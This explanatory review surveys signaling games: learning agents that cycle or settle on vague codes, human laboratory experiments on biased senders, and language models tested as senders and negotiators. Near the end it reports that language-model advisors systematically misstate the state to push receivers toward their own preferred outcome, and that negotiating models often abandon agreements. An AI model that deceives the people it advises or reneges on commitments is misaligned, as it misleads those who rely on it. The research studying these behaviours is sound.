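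In state 0.9, the sender's loss from red falls from 0.160 to 0.146, so it uses red more. In state 0.1, the loss rises from 0.160 to 0.175, so it uses red less. Both changes further raise the average state in which the sender uses red. This moves the receiver's answer to red further from 0.5, which gives the sender more reason to keep shifting its use of red. Other messages come to indicate low states in the same way.

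The two-box game lacks this feedback, because the receiver may open the same box as before even when the light becomes slightly informative. Here the receiver can choose any number, so it responds to even a slight change in the code. The sender's randomness can still keep babbling stable for a while. According to a stability condition in Calvano and colleagues' proof, babbling breaks down once the temperature falls below about 0.18, which is twice the variance of the state in this game.

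### Why the sender rarely reveals everything

Full revelation would give both agents their best payoff, but it is hard to sustain early in training, when random messages lead the receiver to move its answers toward the middle. If a tenth of messages are random, the receiver answers a report of 0.2 with 0.23 and a report of 0.15 with 0.185, so in state 0.2 the sender does better by reporting 0.15. Similar exaggeration pushes reports toward 0 in other low states and toward 1 in high states, until groups of states at each end share a message.

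When exploration fades, these groups can survive because the sender has no free message with which to split them. The receiver answers 0.5 to any message that appears only at random. That answer is perfect in state 0.5, so the sender learns to use all the spare messages in that state. If the sender tried one of them in state 0, the receiver would answer 0.5, which is far from the answer that earns the sender the most reward.

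Calvano and colleagues prove that, with shared interests, the sender can settle only on equilibria with three properties:

- Each message covers an unbroken run of states.
- The middle state shares its messages with no other state.
- Neighboring groups differ in size by at most one state.

The states at the boundaries limit the group sizes. Suppose one message covers 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and the next covers 0.2 and 0.25. The receiver answers them with 0.075 and 0.225, which are equally far from 0.15. If the sender in state 0.15 occasionally uses the second message, both answers fall, which makes the second message the better choice for that state. The sender then moves state 0.15 to the smaller group, leaving two groups of three.

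With 21 states, the least informative code that meets all three conditions reveals the middle state and has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of it, moving outward. It removes 98% of the variance, which is the lower limit that Calvano and colleagues report. They ran 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points, and all of them settled:

| Starting code | Lowest variance removed | Median | Highest |
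|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 98.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Full revelation | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

No run ended in full revelation. The lower limit approaches 100% as the number of states grows, because the largest group grows only with the square root of that number. The figure is also high because it measures variance, and merging neighboring states loses little of it. The least informative code removes only about 68% of the entropy.

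### Why a biased sender never settles

The results change when the bias exceeds half the gap between states, a threshold of 0.025 with 21 states. Above this threshold, full revelation is no longer an equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender can't settle on any equilibrium if the remaining exploration is small enough.

Above this bias, every equilibrium groups some states together, so the sender has more messages than it needs. If it uses several of them interchangeably for one group, a small difference between two of them grows, just as a small difference between babbling messages grows when interests agree.

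Alternatively, the sender could send the spare messages only at random. In standard theory, the receiver may respond to a message that nobody sends in whatever way preserves the equilibrium. With lasting exploration, however, a spare message is equally likely in every state, so the receiver answers with 0.5. If the bias is 0.1, this is the sender's ideal response in state 0.4, so the sender starts to use the message there and the equilibrium breaks.

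### One turn of the cycle

In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, Calvano and colleagues found that the sender never stopped changing its code, although one or more groups of states at the top of the range were stable. In lower states, the code came close to fully revealing the state at any given time, but the sender kept exaggerating and the meanings of the messages kept changing.

The table follows one message, red, through a simplified cycle at a bias of 0.1.

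| States in which the sender uses red | Receiver's answer | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | In state 0.3, the sender wants 0.4 and starts to use red |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.35 | In state 0.4, the sender wants 0.5 and moves to a message with a higher answer |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | In state 0.2, the sender wants 0.3 and starts to use red |
| After similar steps, only 0 | 0 | In state 0, the sender wants 0.1 and moves to another message |
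| None, except at random | 0.5 | In state 0.4, the sender wants 0.5 and starts to use red again |

The meaning of "red" sinks one step at a time, then jumps back up once the sender has stopped using it. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator. Krieger describes a similar pattern in English, where words such as "very" and "really" lose force through overuse and can regain it after falling out of use for a while.

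The messages stay informative because each exaggeration takes time to spread. In equilibrium, messages have to be vague enough that the sender has no reason to exaggerate. When play cycles instead of settling, the sender nearly always has a reason to exaggerate in some state, but the receiver discounts each exaggeration as it appears, and in higher states the sender switches to a different message.

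### Payoffs above the best equilibrium

At both biases, the sender and receiver each earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The sender's average loss is the receiver's plus b², as in equilibrium, so any code that helps one helps the other by the same amount.

The benchmarks for 21 states, which follow from the game's payoffs, show how much room there was for improvement:

| Bias | Agent | Loss under full revelation | Loss in best equilibrium | Loss under babbling |
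|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Receiver | 0 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | Sender | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | Receiver | 0 | 0.058 | 0.092 |
| 0.2 | Sender | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.132 |

On average, the cycling agents lost more than they would have under full revelation but less than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform unable to commit to honest advice could earn more by letting such an algorithm choose its advice than by calculating and playing the best equilibrium.

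These runs are a counterexample to the hard limit that Garrido-Merchán describes. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses the most informative equilibrium as its standard for identifying senders that reveal more than this limit allows. But revealing more isn't necessarily a sign of concern for the receiver, because a selfish learner can also do it while constantly trying to exaggerate.

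The payoff result has two limitations. Calvano and colleagues calculated payoffs from the final code of each of 1,000 runs and averaged them, so the result doesn't show how uninformative the code becomes at the worst points in the cycle. They also assumed that the receiver learned of every change in the code immediately. A receiver that lagged behind would misread some messages, and the resulting losses could outweigh its gains from the extra information.

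### Slower exploration decay helps in one case and hurts in the other

When interests agreed and the temperature fell very slowly, the sender nearly always escaped the codes with large groups at the ends and reached full revelation. When the sender was biased, lowering the temperature slowly enough had the opposite effect and reduced the sender's average payoff. The receiver's average payoff must have fallen by the same amount.

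A designer who doesn't know whether the agents' interests conflict therefore can't assume that more exploration is safer. Calvano and colleagues don't explain why more exploration hurts in the biased case. They also rescaled the payoffs in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the slowest decay lowered payoffs to the level of the best equilibrium or below it.

In contrast, Condorelli and Furlan's agents came closer to the most informative equilibrium when exploration declined more slowly. The two results may be compatible, because Condorelli and Furlan's agents started with payoffs below that equilibrium's, while Calvano and colleagues' agents started with payoffs above it.

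### Why Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled

The larger disagreement is about whether agents settle at all. Condorelli and Furlan found that all their baseline runs converged, mostly to equilibria, even with a biased sender. Near the few biases where agents missed an exact equilibrium, the average gain from switching to a best response was still only about 0.00085 at most. Several features of the two experiments differ:

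| Feature | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns at the same rate as the sender | Always responds optimally to the current code |
| Exploration late in training | Fades to zero | One message in 1,000 stays random |
| States | 6, with versions using 3 and 9 | 21 |
| Receiver's possible actions | 11 in the six-state game | Any number |

The number of states is unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself. The argument against stable equilibria also applies to six states once the bias exceeds 0.1, yet Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled under those conditions. The receiver's limited set of actions is also an unlikely cause, since it includes 0.5, the action that gives the sender a reason to use a spare message.

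Whether the sender keeps to an equilibrium depends on how the receiver answers messages that the sender no longer uses. At a bias of 0.175, the most informative six-state equilibrium separates states 0 and 0.2 from the higher states, and the receiver answers 0.1 for the lower group and 0.7 for the higher one. If the receiver answered an unused message with 0.5, the sender would have a reason to use that message in states 0.2 and 0.4, where its ideal answers are 0.375 and 0.575. Of the receiver's 11 possible answers, only 0, 0.1 and 0.7 give the sender no reason to use the message in any state.

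Condorelli and Furlan's receiver can keep such a harmless answer indefinitely because it updates its estimates for a message only when that message arrives. If its answer to a redundant message gives the sender a reason to use it, the sender starts using the message and the receiver learns a new answer. Otherwise, the sender avoids the message, and once exploration has faded, neither agent learns anything more about it. Training can therefore stop only when the remaining answers are harmless. Condorelli and Furlan observed this outcome in their version with nine messages, where the receiver's answers to the redundant messages gave the sender no reason to use them.

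Lasting exploration would disturb this arrangement even if the receiver learned slowly. Suppose the receiver answers a spare message with 0.1. If the message keeps arriving at random from all six states, that answer loses 0.277 on average, compared with 0.117 for an answer of 0.5. The receiver should eventually move from 0.1 to an answer near 0.5, which would give the sender an incentive to use the message. The difference in exploration is therefore the more likely reason that one group's agents settled and the other's didn't. The receiver's speed could still matter, because a slow receiver may keep its harmless answers for a very long time.

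### An experiment that could decide

Researchers have so far tested only two of the four combinations of receiver and exploration.

| Receiver | Exploration fades to zero | One message in 1,000 stays random |
|---|---|---|
| Learns at the sender's rate | Settles, as Condorelli and Furlan found | Apparently untested |
| Always responds optimally | Apparently untested | Cycles, as Calvano and colleagues found |

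The most useful new experiment would keep Condorelli and Furlan's learning receiver and six states, set the bias at 0.175, and make one in 1,000 of the sender's messages random throughout training. If the agents' signaling code then kept changing, lasting exploration would be enough to explain the disagreement. If the agents still settled, the receiver's speed would be the more likely cause. Condorelli and Furlan have published their source code, so the change would be easy to make.

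The experiment would need a different stopping rule. Condorelli and Furlan stop a run when both agents' policies have barely changed for 10,000 rounds. With six states, six messages and one random message in 1,000, the sender would try a given spare message in a given state only about once every 36,000 rounds. A run could therefore stop before the sender had tried the message that would break the equilibrium. A fixed length of 10 million rounds would allow about 280 tries of each combination.

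Researchers could then vary the receiver's learning rate. Calvano and colleagues prove that their results extend to a learning receiver if, over time, it comes to learn much faster than the sender. They conjecture that communication would be less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender. The sender would then adjust to outdated answers and tend to overcorrect, which could widen the cycles or make communication collapse into babbling. Testing this would require recording the receiver's actual payoff, rather than the payoff it could have earned by reading each message correctly.

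In one case, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two networks that both learned, and messages stayed useful even though neither agent settled. However, their game was played on a circle and had no informative equilibrium to settle on.

### Information without equilibrium in evolving populations

Cycling codes appeared in evolutionary theory before anyone studied them in Q-learners. In *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012), the philosopher Elliott Wagner examined a signaling game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss and the payoffs resemble rock-paper-scissors. In his model, large populations of senders and receivers evolve under the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies spread when they earn more than average.

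No equilibrium of this game transmits information, but the populations needn't reach one. When messages become informative, receivers exploit them, senders change their code, and receivers adapt again. The resulting motion is chaotic, and messages carry partial information along the way. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) attributes this motion to a strange attractor, a complicated pattern toward which a system moves. Wagner's own analysis finds no attractors, so where the populations start permanently affects the motion.

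In the long run, neither side benefits from the information in this game. Under the replicator dynamic, a population's average payoff over time is at least as high as any fixed strategy would have earned. Senders can guarantee their babbling payoff by always sending the same message, and receivers can guarantee theirs by ignoring messages. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, both must average exactly what babbling would give them. Calvano and colleagues' agents can both gain from cycling only because their interests partly coincide.

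Huttegger and colleagues compare several models of evolution and learning to see which results depend on the model. Their urn learners follow the same rule as the players in the two-box example, adding balls for choices that succeed.

| Game | Large populations | Small populations | Urn learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interests, two equally likely states | Almost always reach a perfect code | Favor a perfect code | Always reaches a perfect code |
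| Shared interests, more states | Can settle on an imperfect code | Favor a perfect code | Can settle on an imperfect code |
| Partial conflict, with babbling as the only equilibrium | No information in the example studied | Use a perfect code most of the time in the same example | Unknown in 2014 |
| Opposed interests | Partial information without settling | Not reported | Unknown in 2014 |

Agents with shared interests can develop imperfect codes without Q-learning too. In large populations and among urn learners, some states may share a message while others have more than one. Random mutation can help remove poor outcomes in large populations, but this can depend on how the senders' mutation rate compares with the receivers'.

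The results for partial conflict depend more on the model. In Huttegger and colleagues' example, the state is high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. The receiver wants its action to match the state, while the sender always prefers the high action. The only equilibria are babbling equilibria, where the receiver always chooses low. Yet a small population with very rare mutations spends 57% of its time using a perfect code and only 19% in equilibrium.

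The sizes of the sender's gains explain this. The sender earns 0.48 on average under babbling, 0.88 from an honest code that the receiver follows, and 1 from exploiting that receiver by always claiming the state is high. Honesty also raises the receiver's payoff from 0.6 to 1. In a small population, chance strongly affects which mutants take over, but bigger gains improve their odds. The move from babbling to honesty is therefore more likely than the move from honesty to exploitation, which adds only 0.12 to the sender's payoff. As the population grows, it spends less time communicating honestly.

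The behavior in Krieger's simulations falls between convergence and cycling. Separate populations of 100 speakers and 100 listeners played a game with three states, three words and five actions, starting from a fully informative language. Speakers mostly kept all three words at low conflict. They mostly used two at moderate conflict and one at high conflict, in line with the most informative equilibria. But words changed places more often as conflict grew, because speakers kept using words for low states to seek stronger responses.

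At the highest levels of conflict, that second finding is weaker evidence of a chase, because most speakers used a single word for every state. One word could therefore replace another without changing what listeners learned. To distinguish such drift from the cycle that Calvano and colleagues describe, researchers would have to measure how much information the words carried before and after each change.

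## People and language models under the same incentives

Most of the agents described so far began training with symbols that meant nothing to them. People in laboratory experiments usually share a language, but an experimenter can keep them from using it by giving them arbitrary symbols to communicate with. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, describe a 1998 experiment that did this with shared rewards, two states and two messages. Six senders and six receivers met in random pairs for 20 rounds, and everyone could see which messages senders had used in each state so far. Communication succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, no better than guessing, and 95% of the time in the last.

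### Four incentive conditions, with and without words

The same four researchers studied games with conflicting interests in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 2001). The sender learned which of three states held, and the receiver chose among five actions. Three actions were each best for one state, a fourth was best if the receiver knew only that the state was 1 or 2, and a fifth was best if it knew nothing about the state. Some groups had meaningless messages, while others had the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the labels on the actions and so read as recommendations.

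Every group played 20 rounds of Game 1 and then 40 rounds of Game 2, 3 or 4.

| Game | Full revelation | Predicted separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An equilibrium that the sender prefers in all three states | Every state separate |
| 2 | An equilibrium that the sender prefers in two states | State 3 separate from 1 and 2 |
| 3 | An equilibrium that the sender prefers in one state | State 3 separate from 1 and 2 |
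| 4 | Not an equilibrium | State 3 separate from 1 and 2 |

The predictions come from Blume and colleagues' partial common interest condition. It divides the states into groups such that, in every state, the sender prefers the actions that suit that state's group to those that suit another group. Different groups must also call for different actions. The prediction is the finest division that meets both requirements.

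A two-state game from the survey has the same kind of conflict as states 1 and 2 of Game 4. The survey game's states are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In this condition, a sender in state 2 would rather have the receiver take action 1 than action 2, so equilibrium theory predicts that messages will not reveal the state and the receiver will always choose the safe action. If receivers believed the claim "state 1" and responded to any other message with action 2, senders in state 2 would also claim "state 1". Receivers who took action 1 would then earn only 1.5 on average, less than the 2 they would earn from the safe action.

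In the last five rounds of Game 4 with meaningful messages, human senders in state 1 always got their favorite action. This outcome is not part of any equilibrium. Senders in state 2 often imitated them, but others asked for the action they liked best. That request revealed the state, and receivers could have exploited it, but many took the requested action. Blume and colleagues call this "sucker behavior".

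The payoffs in the two-state game suggest why it could last. A sender in state 2 earns 2 if it asks for the safe action and gets it, but only 1 if it pretends that the state is 1, so it has no reason to pretend. Both players then average 2.5, compared with 2 in equilibrium. Any single receiver could gain by answering the request with action 2, but if all of them did so, senders in state 2 would start claiming to be in state 1. Receivers can tolerate some false claims, because they do better by believing "state 1" as long as fewer than half of the senders in state 2 say it.

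### Why the coarser prediction did better

Blume and colleagues compared their condition with three ways of selecting an equilibrium: choosing the one in which messages lead to the largest number of different actions, the one with the highest average payoffs, or the one that passes Farrell's test. None was reliable in all four games. Each selects an equilibrium, so it fails when players settle on something else, and no equilibrium passes Farrell's test in Game 4.

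The partial common interest condition uses only the players' preferences. It predicts which groups of states the messages should distinguish but not what happens within a group, so neither imitation nor gullibility in states 1 and 2 counts against it. The data never rejected its predictions about how behavior should change with incentives, partly because those predictions are less specific. It makes the same prediction for Games 2, 3 and 4, although the conflict differs among them.

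Communication developed under all four conditions, whether or not messages had established meanings. Without a common language, it was less likely to develop and took longer, according to an earlier version of the paper, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1997). Senders also separated state 3 more cleanly when messages had established meanings, but those meanings changed during play. In Game 4, some senders at first recommended actions that were good for the receiver and bad for themselves. After 40 rounds, almost all either asked for their own favorite action or imitated a sender in another state.

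### Raising the bias in the laboratory

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's model. States and actions were numbered 1 to 4, and a message could name one state or a range of neighboring states. Four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds in changing pairs. Messages became less informative as the senders' and receivers' preferences diverged. Receivers' actions also matched the state less often, but this was clear only between conditions with substantially different biases. The equilibrium with the highest average payoffs did not explain the results.

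In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a 2003 working paper published in revised form in 2006, Cai and Wang point out a weakness in this design. With four states, a receiver that learns nothing is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If it breaks the tie by following the message, babbling looks the same as full revelation half the time.

Their own experiment had five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and nine actions (1 to 9), so every group of neighboring states had a clear best action. They used biases of 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4, which correspond to about 0.06, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. No two students played each other twice, so receivers couldn't punish a lie later. The sender named a number or had the computer pick one at random from a set, and the receiver saw only the number.

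### Did people communicate too much or too little?

Cai and Wang's title refers to overcommunication, but the June 2024 version of Condorelli and Furlan's paper cites the same experiment as evidence of "slight under-communication relative to the most informative equilibrium". Both pairs use that equilibrium as their benchmark, and the data contain support for both descriptions, depending on whether one looks at messages or actions.

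Cai and Wang report correlations between states, messages and actions. Squaring them gives the share of the state's variance that the messages or actions account for, which is easier to compare with the earlier results.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | People's messages | People's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 84% | 77% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 15% | 4% |

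People's messages revealed more about the state than the equilibrium allows at every bias except the smallest, while their actions reflected less of the state than the equilibrium allows at every bias except the largest. Condorelli and Furlan's description fits people's actions, although the two researchers measure their own agents' communication by the information in the messages.

Cai and Wang's comparison makes the excess look bigger than it does here. They assume that an equilibrium sender with a bias of 1.2 says "1" or "3" at random when the state is 1 or 3, and "5", "7" or "9" at random otherwise. The correlation between state and message is then only 0.75, compared with 0.896 among the students. But a receiver that knew this code would ignore the random part, which raises the correlation to 0.866. By that standard, the students' excess at biases of 1.2 and 2 is small enough to be chance,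 and the overcommunication is unmistakable only at a bias of 4.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants in a related five-state game.

### Useful information, badly used

At a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, so its payoffs are the no-communication baseline. Receivers averaged 65.8 points, below the baseline of 71.6, while senders averaged 36.9, above the baseline of 29.5. This fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' definition of manipulation, since information passed and receivers did worse than they would have without communication. At the three smaller biases, both senders and receivers earned more than the baseline.

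The receivers' losses came from how they read the messages. When they saw "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. Taking the message literally and choosing 5 would have earned a receiver about 70 points, while choosing 3 would have earned about 80. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalyzes the data and also finds that the receivers' average action shifted away from what they would have chosen with no message in every version of the experiment. In equilibrium, the two should be equal, however biased the sender is.

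Cai and Wang explain these results by supposing that people reason a few steps from the literal meaning of a message. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. The next sender expects to be believed, so it names the action it wants, which is the state plus the bias. The next receiver subtracts the bias, and a sender that expects this exaggerates further. With a bias of 4, that last sender always says "9", which was the most common message. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types. Random pairing often matched senders with receivers who had reasoned a different number of steps, so much of the information in the messages went unused.

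The data don't settle whether this explanation is right, because a model in which players understand one another but choose somewhat randomly also fits well. If the explanation is right, literal meaning gives people an honest code that they can start from when they exaggerate, which agents with arbitrary symbols lack.

People in the laboratory also had much less practice than the trained agents. Cai and Wang saw no clear trend over 31 rounds, whereas Condorelli and Furlan's agents needed at least 200,000 rounds to settle. The laboratory results are therefore poor evidence about what people would do after that much practice, and overcommunication at high bias might be an early stage that the agents also pass through.

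### Language models that negotiate

A language model also starts with a human language, and it can play the game without being trained on it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a pool of resources. Each model had private projects that needed particular mixes, such as three units of wood and two of stone. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything.

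Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the most that two models can earn together by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. A ratio of 1 means both models can carry out their best plans at once. In the most competitive condition the ratio is 0.5, so if each model could earn 100 alone, for example, the two together could earn at most 100.

| Ratio | Share of best joint reward without talk | With talk |
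|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1 | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Even when the models compete, they share an interest in not ordering too much, because then both lose everything. In the most competitive condition, this happened in 78% of rounds without talk and about 30% with it. Much of the gain from talking thus came from avoiding an outcome that was bad for both. Noukhovitch and colleagues' negotiators likewise began to benefit from symbols once the rules gave them a problem to solve together.

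Private information seems to have been a smaller obstacle than difficulty keeping to a plan. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects from the start, the pair's score rose only from 79.6% to 85.3%, averaged over the three levels of conflict. An automated judge found that a model had abandoned an agreement in 42% of the rounds in which orders exceeded supply. Some models may have broken agreements for gain and others may have lost track of them, but the experiment can't distinguish these cases. The joint score also doesn't show how often one model profited at the other's expense.

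### Language models as biased senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* comes much closer to the experiments with trained agents, because it uses Crawford and Sobel's game itself. Eight language models acted as senders. Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and the model wrote a short message. The figures below show how much of the state's entropy the messages removed, with the state sorted into 20 equal bins. They exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format.

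| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Entropy removed in equilibrium | Entropy removed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

Informativeness fell as the bias rose, as theory predicts, but it stayed far above the equilibrium limit. The models typically reported the state plus the bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, such a model would write "0.52". The statement is false, but anyone who knows the pattern can subtract 0.12 and recover the state exactly. This is the second step in Cai and Wang's sequence, where the sender names the action it prefers and assumes the receiver will believe it.

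High informativeness is weak evidence that a model is trying to be truthful. The messages were honest only when the bias was zero, and prompts that stressed honesty had almost the same effect as prompts that told the model to maximize its own payoff.

This also does not show that the models lost anything by revealing so much. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages afterward, and it learned to undo the exaggeration. With this receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 on average if it reveals everything and about 0.050 if it uses the vaguer two-interval equilibrium code. That code is an equilibrium because the sender cannot do better when the receiver expects it, but these models faced a different receiver.

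Some of the models could produce the vague code when the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four models designed for extended reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, and the other four almost never did. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. For most of the reasoning models, it is unclear whether they worked out the intervals from the payoffs or applied a familiar formula to the number they were given. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly used the correct code instead, and it did so in at most 35% of messages.

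These experiments tested models as senders, and it is less clear how models behave as receivers. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether language models copy, amplify or weaken human biases in communication, such as trusting a sender who has an obvious motive to mislead.

### What borrowed language can show about learned codes

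Neither of these experiments used rewards from the game to train the models. A sender in *Truthful AI Advisors* never found out how the receiver had responded, so it could not discover that adding twice the bias would work better against a receiver that subtracts it once. If both sides kept adjusting, they might enter the chase that Calvano and colleagues describe. The experiments therefore do not show whether a code that is informative on first use would survive training on the sender's reward.

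Language models start with human language, so they also don't need to invent a code, which many of the trained pairs failed to do. Eccles and colleagues' agents babbled under shared rewards because they could not find a code, whereas a language model can treat "0.52" as more than "0.40" from the start. This gives messages the ordering that Gordon and colleagues assume in their argument for the most informative equilibrium. Language models are therefore a reasonable test of theories that take literal meaning for granted, but they can't tell us much about whether selfish agents can build a code from nothing. Blume and colleagues' groups with meaningless messages are a closer human counterpart to the agents trained from scratch.

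An experimenter could make the same comparison with language models by training a model on the sender's reward, against a receiver that also learns, once with ordinary numbers as messages and once with arbitrary symbols. The numbers would give the agents an informative code to start from, which would help show whether they had failed to find a code or had an incentive to abandon one.
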